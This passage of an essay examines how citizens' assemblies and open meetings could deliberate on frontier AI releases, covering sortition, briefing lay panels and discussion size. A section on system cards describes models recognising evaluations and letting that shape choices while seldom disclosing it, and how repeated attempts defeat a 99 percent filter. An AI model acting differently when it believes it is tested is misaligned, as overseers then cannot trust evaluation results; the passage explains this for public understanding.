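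The obvious fixes have limited effect. Asking speakers to name their employer informs listeners but does not change the mix of people attending. Letting only local residents decide excludes supporters bused in from elsewhere, but also most of the people the model affects. Organisers could keep the meeting small by drawing lots among those who turn up, but if two thirds of them are campaigners, about two thirds of those chosen will be too. Changing the mix requires inviting people who would not otherwise have come.

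### Drawing 105 people from the whole world

Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose participants by stratified lottery, a draw balanced to include different groups. The Global Assembly on Food and Climate tried this worldwide in 2026. The Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, led the coalition behind the assembly, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Global Civic Assembly to deliberate on food systems and climate change*. The organisers explain the method in Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*.

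The organisers began by choosing places. In September 2025 an algorithm picked 105 points on the map, using NASA population data so that a crowded district was far more likely to get a point than a desert. On its own, this would have given every person on Earth nearly the same chance of being selected. The organisers then adjusted the draw by capping the number of points for each country and UN region, requiring at least 60 countries, and giving slightly more weight to the places most threatened by climate change.

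From September to December, regional teams looked for a trusted community organisation near each point. Each of these hosts was to recruit five to ten candidates, which implies a worldwide pool of roughly 500 to 1,000 people.

In early January 2026 a second algorithm selected one candidate from each of the 105 points. It had to choose them together so that the whole group resembled the world's population by gender, age, education and other traits. Separate draws might easily have produced 65 men, or hardly anyone without secondary schooling. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Anna's story* recounts that Anna Mbabazi, a farmer in Uganda, got a phone call inviting her to apply, joined the pool for her area and was then selected for its single place.

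The members met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March. They worked in groups arranged by time zone, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, while the hosts handled translation and practical problems. The organisers paid members for their time, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. Pay and translation remove some of the barriers that kept people away from Zuccotti Park. A general assembly could offer both, but it would struggle to budget for them without knowing how many people were coming.

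The assembly produced 22 recommendations. Rich Wilson, who works for Iswe, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that each had the support of at least 85 percent of members, and that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, including among people from livestock-farming communities. Wilson takes this as proof that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence. He may be right, but the shift could also come from the choice of evidence, and his employer ran the process.

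A group of 105 people is a small sample of the world's population. If the world were evenly split on some question, a purely random group of that size would have between 40 and 60 percent of its members on each side about 19 times in 20. A minority making up 1 percent of humanity, or some 80 million people, would have no member at all in about a third of such draws. Quotas prevent these accidents for the traits that organisers count, but those traits do not normally include opinions about AI. The organisers accept the small number because they want a real conversation, which seems reasonable, but a vote of 55 to 50 in such a body would be very weak evidence of what most people in the world think.

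Letting local hosts choose the candidates is a bigger weakness than the assembly's size. The places were chosen at random, but in each one a local organisation chose the five to ten people who could be considered for a seat. People who had never dealt with a community organisation, or who distrusted the local one, were presumably less likely to be chosen.

### People who decline

At best, a democratic lottery gives each person a roughly equal chance of being invited. The people invited can refuse, and most do. Advocates sometimes write as if chance alone decided who takes part. *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, for example, describes a democratic lottery as giving each person a roughly equal chance of selection. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a British citizens' assembly of 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, and a little over 1,700 people volunteered for about 110 places, so roughly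 94 percent of the invitations produced no volunteer. The published outline of the global assembly's method gives no comparable figure, and one would be hard to interpret because hosts approached people they could already reach.

A high refusal rate does harm mainly when the people who refuse differ from those who accept. Suppose that half the population is worried about AI and half is not, and that organisers send 10,000 invitations. If 6 percent of the worried accept and 3 percent of the others do, the pool contains 300 worried people and 150 who are not. A final draw that balances only age, sex and region will then produce an assembly that matches the population on those traits, but about two thirds of its members will be worried about AI.

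Organisers can correct this by asking people about their attitudes and setting a quota for the answers, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change. For AI, they would first have to decide what the right share is. Based on the polls Hendrix collected, an American assembly of 100 might need either 55 or 77 members who think AI is moving too fast, depending on which poll's wording the organisers use. Even then, the quota would not correct for the absence of people who refuse to take part because they think such exercises are pointless, which would make any result look better than it should.

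Even so, a lottery produces a much more representative assembly than open attendance does on the traits the organisers measure. With a quota for education, a gap as wide as the one in New York would be very unlikely. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also claims that random selection "shields against capture". This is largely true of packing, since no company could place 76 employees in an assembly whose members it cannot choose. But capture could still happen earlier, through whoever appoints the hosts, sets the quotas and selects the speakers.

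### A witness that rivals could trust

The most prominent proposal to use a lottery for frontier AI is a September 2026 essay by Audrey Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. It appeared after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Within hours of Amodei's statement, Sam Altman had made the same promise about access for OpenAI.

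Landemore and Tang think that such agreement cannot stop the race while Washington and Beijing distrust each other. They compare the situation to the "stag hunt" from game theory. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they will catch a stag and eat for days. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the hare, and a hunter settles for it only after losing confidence in the others.

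Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks its rival will keep to the slowdown with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which beats racing only when *p* is above three quarters. Raising each side's confidence in the other above that level is enough to change their behaviour without coercion.

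In the essay, evaluators looking inside the companies would provide part of that confidence, and the citizens' assembly would provide the rest by acting as a witness. The assembly would be independent of both frontier developers and national governments, so no party to the race would have chosen who judges it.

In an earlier Fortune article (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota wanted the United Nations to commission the process and groups that included leaders in AI to organise it. They wanted the governing body to include former members of citizens' assemblies, balanced between richer and poorer countries. In her August 2026 essay, Landemore still saw the UN as the natural convener of a global assembly, and she also set out a faster, three-tier consultation. These plans are hard to reconcile with the demand for independence, because governments run the UN and leaders in AI may well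 work for the developers. A workable version would need rules on who pays, who sets the agenda and who can dismiss the organisers.

The argument also depends on the governments seeing the race as a stag hunt. If one of them values winning at 5, more than any shared slowdown, it will race even if it is certain its rival has stopped. President Trump, rejecting calls for a slowdown in September, said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is not worth having if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their answer rests on a claim about how dangerous the technology is, which no witness can settle.

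Even if Beijing and Washington each wanted assurance that the other was respecting a limit, drawing the assembly's members by lot would probably not be enough to provide it. A lottery does have a real advantage over a panel of diplomats, because neither government chooses the members. But a government can put pressure on its own citizens and on the local organisations that recruit them, and its rival would know this. The members would also depend on the evaluators for the facts.

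Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world should join or replace OpenAI's appointed board. This would have brought the public closer to decisions about individual releases.

### Whether a lottery produces representatives

Marina Sitrin described the new movements as wanting no representatives at all. Better quotas and firmer independence would not satisfy a horizontalist who holds that view, because 105 strangers on a video call would still be deciding for everybody else. In one respect they are worse than politicians, because people outside the group did not choose them and cannot remove them.

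Not everyone in the squares of 2011 went that far. Herranz and his co-authors found that the slogan *No nos representan* ("They don't represent us") had several meanings within 15-M. Some people objected to the government's decisions in the economic crisis, others to the electoral system or the culture of the parties. People in the second group could consistently accept a fairer way of choosing representatives. Tang combines the two traditions. In *Interview with Cristina Fominaya* (2025), she describes her work as "conservative anarchism", which honours existing institutions and changes them without coercion.

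In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore replies to the objection by denying that large groups can choose between having representatives and having none. Once a group is too big to meet, whoever does meet is acting for the rest. People who attend an open assembly are therefore representatives, "self-selected" in her terms, even if they reject the word. She argues that representation is democratic when everyone has equal access to the role. A lottery provides this by giving each person the same chance of selection, and regular new draws pass the role on.

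Most of this is convincing when applied to a frontier model. Three hundred people in a New York square would be deciding for hundreds of millions of absent users, as would 105 people chosen by lot. Sitrin's position is strongest where the people present decide only for themselves, as they did when they bought mops.

Equal access, however, means less as the population grows. With 105 places for some eight billion people, each person's chance is about one in 80 million, and a member of the public could go thousands of assemblies without being selected. An open assembly at least lets someone who cares a great deal and lives nearby attend and speak without waiting to be chosen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a related doubt. It urges researchers to study the lasting publics that shape how people behave, whereas much work on AI and democracy has concentrated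 on short-lived panels. A programmers' association or a patients' group will still exist a year after a release, when the effects are known, but an assembly chosen by lot will usually have disbanded.

### When a release affects every country

A general assembly in New York that was open to anyone could have debated the June directive against foreign users of Anthropic's models with almost none of the people affected present. Holding the meeting online would help those who have a good connection and a free hour and who speak the language used.

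A consensus assembly can accurately report the reasons and objections people raised, and that nobody present felt strongly enough to stop the proposal, but not what share of the public agrees. This limitation matters less when the task is to find out what the developer has overlooked. If one hospital technician explains that a safeguard would lock her out during an attack, her point is as good as if a thousand people had made it.

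A global lottery supports a different claim, that a group resembling the world's population in certain listed ways heard certain evidence and reached these conclusions. People outside the group have not agreed to be bound by them. Even the food and climate assembly, which had members from just over 60 countries, had none from about two thirds of the world's countries. Its organisers also held local community assemblies so that more people could take part.

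Organizers would also have to decide which population an assembly on AI should resemble before drawing any names. A lottery of users would leave out people who never use a model but whose power company might be attacked with one. A lottery of all humanity would give equal weight to people whom a release will barely affect. The food assembly could select more people from places that climate change threatens because people broadly agree on where those are. There is no such agreement about which places AI threatens, and victims of cyberattacks would live in quite different places from workers whose jobs are at risk.

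Landemore concedes that a text drawn from a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. The comparison holds for general principles, which can be revised after more people have had a say. It is much weaker for publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo. An assembly that speaks for only part of the world has a stronger case for recommending a narrow first release, which people elsewhere can still contest, than for approving an irreversible one.

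## Giving participants the technical evidence

Assembly members need some idea of what the tests found, whether they recommend a narrow or a wide first release. Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is a useful example because even specialists disagree about how to read it.

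### Reading a system card

A participant would need to understand roughly what the model can do, how much it would help somebody cause harm, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it behaves without human direction. Although the numbers on these points are simple to read out, most of them are easy to misunderstand.

A capability test gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it gets right. These tests become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on one test, MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. The small gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 therefore reflects the limit of the test and doesn't show that progress had nearly stopped.

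Misuse tests compare people who have the model with people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 3 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 with it. The model has apparently doubled the success rate, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 40. Hearing that the success rate "doubled" would give participants the opposite impression from hearing that there was "no statistically significant difference."

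How well a safeguard works depends partly on how often an attacker can try to get past it. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. The developer may close the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt, but the attacker may open another, so the 99 percent figure means little without a description of the whole system.

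Tests of the model's own behaviour are the hardest to interpret because the model may notice that it is being tested, as with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewed each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and had a judge model score the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models.

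The figure doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 was on its best behaviour in 43 percent of the audits. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model more careful or more reckless, or by how much. This criticism seems fair, and an attentive lay reader could also have made it once somebody had explained the scoring.

Participants could not solve the problem by reading transcripts themselves. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, so a volunteer who read a hundred transcripts would find two or three admissions. The problem persists, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release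 version of Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. A briefing would therefore have to teach people what each number measures and how far to trust it, and teaching them how far to trust it would take much longer.

### The Danish consensus conference

Denmark's consensus conference is the best-known method for preparing lay people to judge technical evidence. In the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament created to assess new technologies, adapted it from American medicine, where panels of specialists weighed the evidence on a treatment and wrote an agreed statement. The Board put lay people on the panels and kept the specialists as witnesses. It held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology.

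The Board first chooses a subject on which a political decision is coming and appoints a planning group with varied views to check that the process is balanced. It then recruits around 14 people with no professional stake in the subject, mixed by age, sex, education and occupation. The panel is too small to represent Denmark statistically, and the Board does not claim that it does.

The panel spends two weekends preparing. Members read a background paper, hear introductory talks and together write a list of questions. They also help choose the experts who will answer those questions, including people the organisers had not thought of. The experts then have some weeks to prepare answers in plain language.

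The conference itself lasts three or four days and is open to the public. The experts give their answers, and the panel cross-examines them about gaps and contradictions. The panel then withdraws to write a report that all its members can accept, often working late into the night. On the last day they read it aloud. The experts may correct factual errors but may not change the conclusions. The report goes to parliament and the press.

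This process differs from a general assembly in size and in how it is run. The same people take part from the first weekend to the last day. They choose their questions before they hear the main evidence, so experts cannot simply present whatever seems important to them.

Evaluations of the method give fairly good evidence that participants learn. In 2008 Patrick Hamlett, Michael Cobb and David Guston ran an American adaptation, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, for 74 people at six sites, on technologies that might enhance human abilities. They gave participants questionnaires before and after, and found that participants knew more about the subject by the end. Many had also become less sure that the benefits would exceed the risks.

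Joanna Goven studied New Zealand's consensus conferences on plant biotechnology and argued that the process left the scientists' framing of the issue largely unchallenged. A panel can question every witness closely and still accept the witnesses' shared idea of what the problem is. If an assembly on a frontier model made this mistake, it would probably assume that the only question is which safeguards to add, when some people would ask whether anybody needs the model yet.

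### What panels on AI have done

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 is the closest recent parallel on AI. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four full days over two weekends. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who did not feel familiar enough with AI. An open meeting on a system card would probably put off the same people, and no one would record how many stayed away.

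On the first day, a professor from the centre explained how AI works, what data, computing power and energy it needs, and what open models are. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security. Participants heard from more experts on the second morning, then small groups wrote down what they had learned. The participants named eight clusters of issues, cut them to five on the third day, and drafted proposals on the fourth, voting where they had to choose. Learning about AI in general therefore took up to a day and a half of the four days.

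The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. The participants chose their own issues, and none of the proposals covers when a developer may release a model. The assembly is therefore evidence about how lay people approach AI policy, not how they approach test results.

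In an exit survey, 39 participants rated the neutrality of the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 on average. They also reported a more favourable view of AI than at the start, a statistically significant shift. The final report gives no before-and-after measure of knowledge, so readers cannot tell how much of the shift came from learning.

The experts' neutrality is open to some doubt. The professor who gave the introduction and spoke again on the second day belongs to the centre that organised the assembly and helped fund it. One of the proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. The participants may well have wanted this anyway, since 57 percent of respondents to the earlier questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies. But the high neutrality ratings don't show that the speakers were balanced,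 because people new to a subject are the least able to spot a one-sided selection.

In spring 2026, the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange in Scotland brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public for one day, with expert input. Its designers called it a stakeholder assembly, and many participants worked in areas that AI policy affects. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, they asked for long-term investment in AI skills, a legal test of public benefit before private firms can use Scottish health data, and a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the UK. A day was enough for people with relevant experience to agree on policies of this kind. The university's account includes no measure of what they learned, and the event is not evidence that people new to the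 subject can master it in a day.

### Starting the briefing again

The Swiss participants were all still there on Sunday, so they could build on Saturday's lecture. In New York, most of the people at one assembly did not attend the next. Suppose a briefing as long as the Swiss one takes three evenings, 200 people attend each evening, and half of each crowd returns the next day, a higher share than in New York. On the fourth evening, when the assembly is due to decide, only about 25 of the 200 people there will have heard the whole briefing.

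The real number would probably be higher, since the keenest people tend to come every time. Even so, the facilitators would have to either repeat the briefing, which wastes the evening for those who know it and leaves little time to talk, or go ahead with a crowd that mostly knows fragments. Consensus makes the second option risky. One newcomer who thinks the 43 percent figure means that the model deceived its testers could block the proposal in good faith, and somebody would have to explain the scoring again before the meeting could continue.

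Recordings and a short printed guide would help participants follow the technical evidence. AI summaries might also help, provided somebody checks them. The organisers could also limit the deciding meeting to people who had attended a briefing. This would work, but it would make the meeting less open, and people who work night shifts, such as nurses, would be the first to miss out.

### Evidence that nobody can read aloud

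A stable, well-briefed group would still lack much of the evidence. The clearest case is an investigation by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data.

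They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Using one capability index, they estimated 1.9 times, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they did the analysis. When they included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

The public can read those numbers but not most of the evidence that persuaded the investigators. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This reason is self-interested but has some merit, since an assembly that wanted to slow the race would defeat its own purpose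 by disclosing information that sped it up.

The missing evidence may also push a public meeting towards a more reassuring answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration shows up clearly only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. People working from public data could therefore reason well and still be less concerned than people who had seen everything.

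*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording correctly describes that figure, but a listener in a public square could not tell from it whether the acceleration was 1.97 or 1.3.

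Anthropic uses a threshold for early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Readers can see a redaction, but they may not notice what is missing when a report summarises its evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for the reviewers to comment on, yet METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that it only summarised. Participants who just counted redactions would badly underestimate how much they were missing, so they would have to ask what evidence each summary is based on.

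An open meeting can't promise to keep sensitive technical evidence confidential, because anyone may attend, including a rival developer's staff and people looking for a way around the safeguards. If the organisers require everybody to sign a confidentiality agreement, they have to check names at the door and turn away those who refuse, so the meeting is no longer a general assembly.

### A limit stated in perplexity

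In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting AI development according to how well a model predicts text. The proposal is public, important and very hard for a lay audience to assess.

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options.

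*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits and not cross them until they understood their models better and had better ways to monitor them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

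Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the loss he associates with each ability: fluent conversation at about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and solutions to long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76. He expects new abilities that nobody can yet test to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers can change the loss by altering how they train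 the model or format the test. A cap on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous approach.

The first objection has good evidence behind it. The capability index here is Anthropic's own, and a higher score is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
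| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower. A release cap set at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

This is a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. He wrote of perplexity and other measurements, and according to 杨 he acknowledged that later training can raise performance without lowering perplexity. The two men still disagree about whether loss should be central to the limit, and the answer depends on how companies would respond to a cap.

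Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on the size of the gap a cap would leave. Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models whose loss stays the same improve at 52 percent of the speed of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading models gained 10 points on the index, models under a cap would still gain about 5, so a cap might at best halve the pace. Ivanov is not sure that this carries over to the leading closed models, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into the other methods.

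I would not expect a lay meeting to choose between 0.75 and 0.70, because neither number means anything to someone outside the field, and specialists are unsure about the scale itself. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scores change with the training data and the way text is split into tokens, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. A meeting also could not settle whether more reinforcement learning would be worse than more pretraining, because that is a forecast nobody has tested.

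A lay meeting could still judge quite a lot. Once somebody has explained the table, most people can see that one number is not enough. They can also judge who should take the measurements. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, so an outsider cannot repeat the test without the company's help. People don't need technical training to understand the problem with a company setting and marking its own test.

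The meeting could also decide what to do when two measures conflict. Stopping whenever either one crosses its limit would catch o3 as well as GPT-4.5, but it would cause more false alarms and more delay. The meeting could also set a limit without naming a number, for instance that developers should not enter a range where they say they have no tests for what might appear. The experts would then have to say where that range begins.

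### Working groups, chosen experts and cleared panels

A working group is the remedy that best fits a general assembly. A dozen volunteers could spend two weekends reading the public documents and writing down their questions, much as a Danish panel does. They could then put those questions to experts who disagree with one another and report briefly to the assembly. The finance group in Zuccotti Park did a simple version of this for spending requests. A working group costs little and needs no permission from the developer.

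After two weekends the group will know far more than everybody else, and most of the assembly will have to depend on its word. This gives the group the kind of informal power that Jo Freeman warned about. The organisers can limit that power by publishing the group's questions and the experts' full answers, asking members who disagree to write their own account, and replacing some of the members for each new question. These measures don't give the group access to anything secret.

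Experts chosen by the assembly could get further. METR's record suggests that outside reviewers with access do not just approve what they read. When Anthropic showed it the unredacted report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found most of the evidence clearly represented. But METR (2026) judged that the February report about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Lay people could follow that criticism, even if they would not have known to make it.

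The assembly would still have to trust the experts about whatever they could not show, and the developer would still decide what the experts saw. METR's agreement with Anthropic included a useful safeguard. It let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. An assembly could insist on the same terms before it accepted an expert's advice. It could then ask whether the withheld evidence made the expert more or less worried than the public evidence did, which the expert could answer without revealing secrets. If two experts with the same access gave different answers, the participants would at least know that the secret evidence did not settle the matter.

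The option that goes furthest is a cleared panel, in which a few participants pass a security check or sign confidentiality agreements, read the evidence in a closed room and report their conclusion to the rest. This lets some members of the public see the evidence themselves, but whoever grants the clearance controls who sits on the panel. A government check could well exclude foreign nationals, who lost access to Anthropic's models under the June directive. Panel members also could not explain their reasons to the assembly, so a participant who objected would have no reasoning to challenge.

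Clearance also helps less than it appears to. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Lay members would need the same experts beside them to understand it. They would be most useful observing the experts' conduct, checking that the developer answered the questions and that the public summary matched the private one. In August, a careful reader with no training in AI could have caught the difference between "less than two" and "about two" by comparing the two versions of Anthropic's report.

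Mowshowitz supports another route, in which Congress subpoenas the full report from Anthropic. Unlike an assembly, legislators can compel a company to hand over documents, and voters can remove legislators from office. Horizontalists would object that this returns the decision to representatives. But when a model's most important test results are secret, an assembly has to rely on someone who has seen them, so it must decide whom to trust and on what terms.

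## Running the discussion as numbers grow

Even people who trust the same account of the evidence need time to discuss it. If everyone speaks for two minutes, a three-hour meeting has time for 90 people. A thousand people would need more than 33 hours, and to finish in three they would have to speak for only about 11 seconds each.

The usual remedy is to split the assembly into small groups. If a thousand people meet in 125 groups of eight, each person gets about 22 minutes to speak in three hours. But if every group then reports back for two minutes, the reports take more than four hours.

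Suppose instead that the talking and the reporting both have to fit into one evening. If *n* people meet for *T* minutes in groups of *g*, and each report lasts *r* minutes, each person can speak for (*T* − *rn*/*g*)/*g* minutes. This is greatest when *g* = 2*rn*/*T*, which gives each person *T*²/(4*rn*) minutes. For a thousand people, three hours and two-minute reports, the best group size is about 22. About 45 groups would talk for an hour and a half, and everyone would then listen to reports for another hour and a half. Each person would get about four minutes to speak, compared with 11 seconds in an undivided meeting. However, each person's time still halves whenever attendance doubles, as in an undivided meeting, so ten thousand people would get 24 seconds each. For a thousand people, cutting the reports to half a minute would allow groups of five or six and 16 minutes per person, but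 everyone would have to listen to 180 reports and remember them.

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) did a similar calculation in *On Democracy*, but allowed each person a more generous ten minutes. A committee of ten would need an hour and forty minutes, a thousand people would need 21 eight-hour days, and ten thousand would need 208. He admits that the exercise is artificial, because much discussion happens outside the meeting and most people there don't want to speak. They are shy, have made up their minds, or have already heard someone make their point. Still, he estimates that considerably fewer than a hundred people can speak at any one meeting. The speakers in effect represent everyone else until the vote, and nothing ensures that they resemble the others. Landemore made this point about the people outside an open assembly, and Dahl's version also applies to most of the people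 inside.

Meeting online would not change this, because electronic communication can remove distance, as Dahl argued in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984), but it does not give people more time to speak. Elections do not solve the problem either, since a member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to every adult in the district would need more than twenty years. A citizens' assembly avoids the limit by staying small and meeting often. The 105 members of the global assembly on food and climate had 42 hours of sessions, enough for 24 minutes each even if they had never split into groups.

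### Groups of five and groups of ten

We can calculate how long people can speak, but that doesn't show whether they are having a discussion. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, tested this with 150 undergraduates, randomly assigned to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student read about a journalism student who had copied part of his final-year work, and ranked 13 issues by importance to the case. The groups then discussed the case for about 20 minutes, as if they were a university committee. Afterwards each student ranked the issues again, this time according to what the group had said and agreed.

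The researchers wanted to know whose view of the meeting each person ended up sharing. They used the transcripts to identify who had said the most in each group and who had most often spoken directly before or after whom. They then compared the rankings, allowing for how much people had agreed beforehand.

In groups of five, people's accounts of the meeting were closest to those of the people they had exchanged remarks with, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In groups of ten, everyone's account moved towards that of the dominant speaker, regardless of who had talked to whom. Speakers in the smaller groups also took shorter turns, averaging 16.8 words against 22.0 in the larger groups, and interrupted each other more often.

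A second experiment helps to explain why. A hundred other students listened to recordings of the discussions. They agreed more about what had mattered when the recording was of a larger group, and the dominant speaker swayed them only in those recordings. This suggests that people in groups of ten were already addressing the whole room, while those in groups of five were replying to whoever had just spoken to them.

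This result matters for consensus in particular because the students were reporting what their group had agreed. If ten people leave a meeting with the most talkative member's version of the agreement, they may believe they have reached a consensus that some of them would not recognise in writing. But the study is limited because the students had no stake in the case and no facilitator. The larger groups also had two minutes per person while the smaller ones had four, so the shortage of time may explain some of the difference. The researchers tried only two sizes, so the study doesn't show whether the change comes at six people or at nine.

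Fay and colleagues cite earlier findings that in discussions among ten or more people, the four or five most active members do most of the talking. Similarly, in a footnote to *Democracy as Public Talk*, the political scientist Frank Bryan cites a 1973 study which found that about seven students took part in college class discussions, however large the class was.

This makes it hard for an assembly to choose a size for its small groups. Groups of five are best for hearing a range of views, but a thousand people would form 200 of them. The groups of 22 that make the best use of an evening are more than twice the size at which the students had stopped having a conversation.

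### Town meetings in Vermont

Bryan also compiled the best long-term record of open meetings. In most towns in Vermont, a small rural state in New England, residents meet once a year to pass budgets, elect officers and settle local questions. Any registered voter may attend, speak and vote. Between 1970 and 1998, Bryan's students attended more than 1,400 of these meetings, where they counted the people present and noted who spoke. Unlike a general assembly, a town meeting decides by majority, usually by a shout of "yea" or "nay".

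In *What If We Held a Democracy; Would Anyone Come?*, Bryan reports an average town meeting attendance of 115. At peak attendance, about a fifth of a town's registered voters were present. Bigger towns had bigger meetings, but attendance did not grow in proportion to population. Every extra 100 residents added about 11 people to the meeting in towns of fewer than 1,000, but only one in towns of more than 2,000. The largest crowd his students counted was 547.

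In the figures that Dahl quotes from Bryan, an average of 139 people were present at a meeting's peak, and 45 spoke at least once. The meeting lasted almost four hours, or five minutes for each speaker. Most of them spoke several times, so an average turn had to fit into about 80 seconds. Bryan writes in *The People's Congress*, an article in The Commons, that 38 percent of those attending typically speak, a larger share than in his university classes.

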